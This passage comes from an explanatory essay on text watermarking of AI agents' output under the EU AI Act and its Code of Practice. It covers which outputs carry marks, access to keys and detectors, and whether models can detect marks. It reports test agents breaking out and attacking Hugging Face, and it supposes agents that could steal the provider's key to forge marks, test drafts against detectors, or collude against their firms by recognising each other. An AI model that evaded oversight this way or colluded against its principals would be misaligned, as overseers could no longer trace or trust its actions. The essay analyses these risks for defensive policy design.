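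The API is especially important for agents, because companies can use it to build their own. If a firm in Texas runs its agent on a recent Claude model, the agent's longer emails carry a mark. If the firm switches to an OpenAI model, they carry one only if somebody at the firm turns it on. An EU firm has more reason to turn it on, because it may count as a provider if it puts an agent into service under its own name. It would then have to make sure that the output is marked, although it could rely on the model supplier's mark.

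Google, Mistral AI and Meta have signed the Code, according to Clubic. Gameblog's *L'Europe impose mercredi deux règles aux IA comme ChatGPT et Claude* (2026) reports that Google has opened to the public its SynthID Detector, which can find marks from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. For OpenAI, this presumably means images and audio, which carry SynthID marks, since textGrain is a different scheme. Mistral and Meta do not seem to have announced a text watermark in their products, although Meta's researchers have published TextSeal2. Gameblog also notes that no tool can yet read every provider's marks.

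### Which of an agent's outputs carry a usable mark

The law's exemptions and the technical limits of watermarks largely overlap. The table combines the guidelines and the Code with detection results for unedited text, assuming the sampler marks everything the model writes.

| What the agent produces | Does EU guidance call for a mark? | How usable would a mark be? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and web requests | No | Hardly at all, since the wording is almost fixed |
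| Program code | No | Weak, with most of the signal in comments and arbitrary names |
| Forwarded quotes and copied passages | No | Hardly at all, since the model chooses few of the words |
| Messages that only other agents read | No | Good if they are long prose, poor if they are commands |
| Reasoning | No | Often good, because it is long, but weaker in mathematics |
| Emails under 200 tokens | No | Poor one at a time, better in groups |
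| Translations | Not as a rule | Good if they are long |
| Long reports and summaries | Yes | Good, especially above 400 tokens |

Suppose the furniture maker's agent writes 300,000 tokens in a week: 200,000 of reasoning, 60,000 of tool calls, 30,000 of short emails, and 10,000 of long texts such as the Friday summary. The law would then require a mark only on the long texts, about 3% of the total. These proportions are invented, but an agent that reasons at length before each short email could easily produce similar ones.

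A provider may mark much more than the law requires. Anthropic's watermark applies to "all generated text by supported models", including text from its coding agent, Claude Code. Read literally, this includes reasoning and tool calls, though Anthropic doesn't mention either. OpenAI marks "eligible" text, but its announcement on X, which ETV Bharat quotes, doesn't define "eligible".

The purchasing manager can test eight 50-token emails together, which would at best be about as reliable as testing one 400-token text. This works only if the provider marks short texts instead of using the Code's 200-token exemption. Providers may find it simpler to mark everything, because a sampler picks one token at a time and the email's length isn't yet determined when it picks the first.

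People are most likely to read the outputs with the best watermarks, while the tool calls that would show Birch's quote was forwarded late carry almost no watermark.

### Text from internal tests and training runs

Agents can cause harm before a company releases them, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, but Article 50 doesn't require marks at that stage. The European Commission says the Act excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

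A watermark cannot be added to text that an agent has already written, so it has to be there before anyone knows it will be needed. For this reason, it would be of little practical use to argue that a laboratory test becomes a real-world test once an agent breaks out and reaches another company's systems.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have announced whether it marks text from internal tests or training runs. Anthropic describes its mark as applied at the level of the model, which might include tests, but its list covers products that customers use. OpenAI's mark depends on the user's location, and it is unclear how that would apply to an agent in a test.

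A watermark could be harder to use in training than in testing. In reinforcement learning, a model often answers the same question many times, and the software rewards the better answers. This works only if the answers differ, and a fixed key makes them more alike. The model might also learn the key's word preferences from its own marked text. A company could avoid both problems by leaving the mark off during ordinary training and turning it on for tests in which agents have tools and might reach the internet.

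A separate key for internal work would make such a mark more useful. If Hugging Face had found text with OpenAI's internal mark in July, OpenAI would have known at once that the attacker was one of its own test agents rather than a customer's agent. With a single shared key, OpenAI would still have had to rule out everyone who used its products.

### Who should hold the key and the mark reader

The rules on access to detection are hard to reconcile. The European Commission expects providers to make detection available to anyone who may be exposed to the content. But according to the law firm PLMJ, the Code gives only specialists access to less reliable methods, such as the detection of watermarks in free-form text. Ball calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency", because software can read the disclosure but the person looking at the text can't.

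OpenAI says, in a statement quoted by Cybernews, that its detector's limitations on short and edited text "contribute to our decision" to start with approved researchers and expert organisations. That is a reasonable precaution while nobody outside the company has confirmed the detector's error rates. A teacher who doesn't understand those error rates could do a lot of damage with the detector.

Companies that run agents have a better claim to access than the current rules recognise. Freshfields's list of groups guaranteed free and unlimited access under the Code includes regulators, the police, the media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, but not companies like the furniture maker. Anthropic also admits selected enterprises, but only if they need to check their own Claude output to meet their obligations under the Act. It isn't clear that the purchasing manager would qualify, since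 she wants to check whether somebody has replaced the model behind her agent.

A yes-or-no answer on the firm's own messages would be enough for her. The provider could limit the number of tests and withhold the score for each token, since those scores made marks easy to remove or forge in experiments by Milis and colleagues. The firm should also deny its agents access to the mark reader, because they could use it to test their drafts.

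The key has to stay with the provider in today's schemes. The sampler uses it for every token, so it must be on or near the servers that run the model. Anybody who copies the key can forge the mark, which makes it a possible target for the provider's own agents. A provider should store the key where its agents can't read it, and replace it if an agent gains access to those servers.

The provider shouldn't be the only one able to test for a watermark, because it has a stake in the result when its own agent may have caused harm. A regulator or an independent laboratory could run the watermark detector in a protected environment without seeing the key. With this arrangement, Hugging Face could have had a text tested without asking the company whose agents were under suspicion.

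The Code may lead to something like this. It requires providers to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027 and, as Freshfields explains, describes several ways to do this. A common interface could send each query to the right detector, or a group of signatories could run a shared one. At present, someone who receives an anonymous email would have to send it to one company after another, which is slow and reveals possibly confidential text to each of them.

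Providers could also embed a public "signpost" that shows which detector to use. In text, the signpost would be a second watermark that anyone can read. Forgers could study it too, so it should only direct readers to the secret mark and never count as proof.

In the longer term, the European Commission wants a detector that works for all providers and runs on people's own devices. For schemes like textGrain and SynthID-Text, the detector would need to contain the secret key or an equivalent, which an expert could probably extract. A local detector would therefore need a scheme with a public key, such as the one by Fairoze and colleagues, or a second key that the provider is willing to publish. Either choice makes the watermark easier to remove.

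### Whether models can notice a mark

Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly described their marks, and later models will probably encounter those descriptions in their training data. A model can learn this way that a mark exists, but recognising it in a particular text is much harder.

Take a distortion-free scheme and a text in which no run of preceding tokens occurs twice. For a reader who knows nothing about the key,

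P(text | mark, key unknown) = P(text | no mark).

Every possible text is equally likely with or without the watermark, so even a very capable model could only guess whether a text is marked. The agent that wrote the text could only guess too. It can see that the sampler picked "grey" where "overcast" was more likely, but this also happens without a watermark.

Repeated answers to the same prompt provide more information. In the earlier weather example, one tournament round raised the probability of "grey" from 20% to 36% for a particular key and preceding text. An agent that sent the same prompt 100 times would get "grey" about 36 times instead of 20, a difference of four standard deviations. It would still need to know that the rate without the watermark was 20%, perhaps from a version of the model that returns its probabilities. The test would also leave 100 identical requests in the log.

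A model trained on marked text could learn something about the key. If a company trains new models partly on the output of older ones and keeps the same key, a new model might assign slightly higher probability to marked text than to unmarked text. If the marking of each token depends on the three tokens before it, the model could learn this only for common phrases, because most combinations of three tokens are too rare. No study seems to have tested whether a current model can recognise a mark in this way.

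If agents could read marks, they might use them to recognise one another. Suppose Alder also uses an agent that runs on the same model as the furniture maker's. If each agent could tell that the other was a copy, they might cooperate at the expense of the two firms, for instance by sharing what each firm is willing to pay.

Agents can do this more easily by asking each other, judging from style, or signing their messages, as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A secret mark gives them almost no advantage over these methods.

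A watermark detector would change that somewhat, because it would let an agent check a claim of identity that another system could fake. Another system can imitate Claude's style and say that it is Claude, but it would have difficulty producing the watermark without the key. As long as access to detectors is restricted, a firm can keep its agents from running this test. If the text carried a publicly readable marker, any agent that can run code could run the test.
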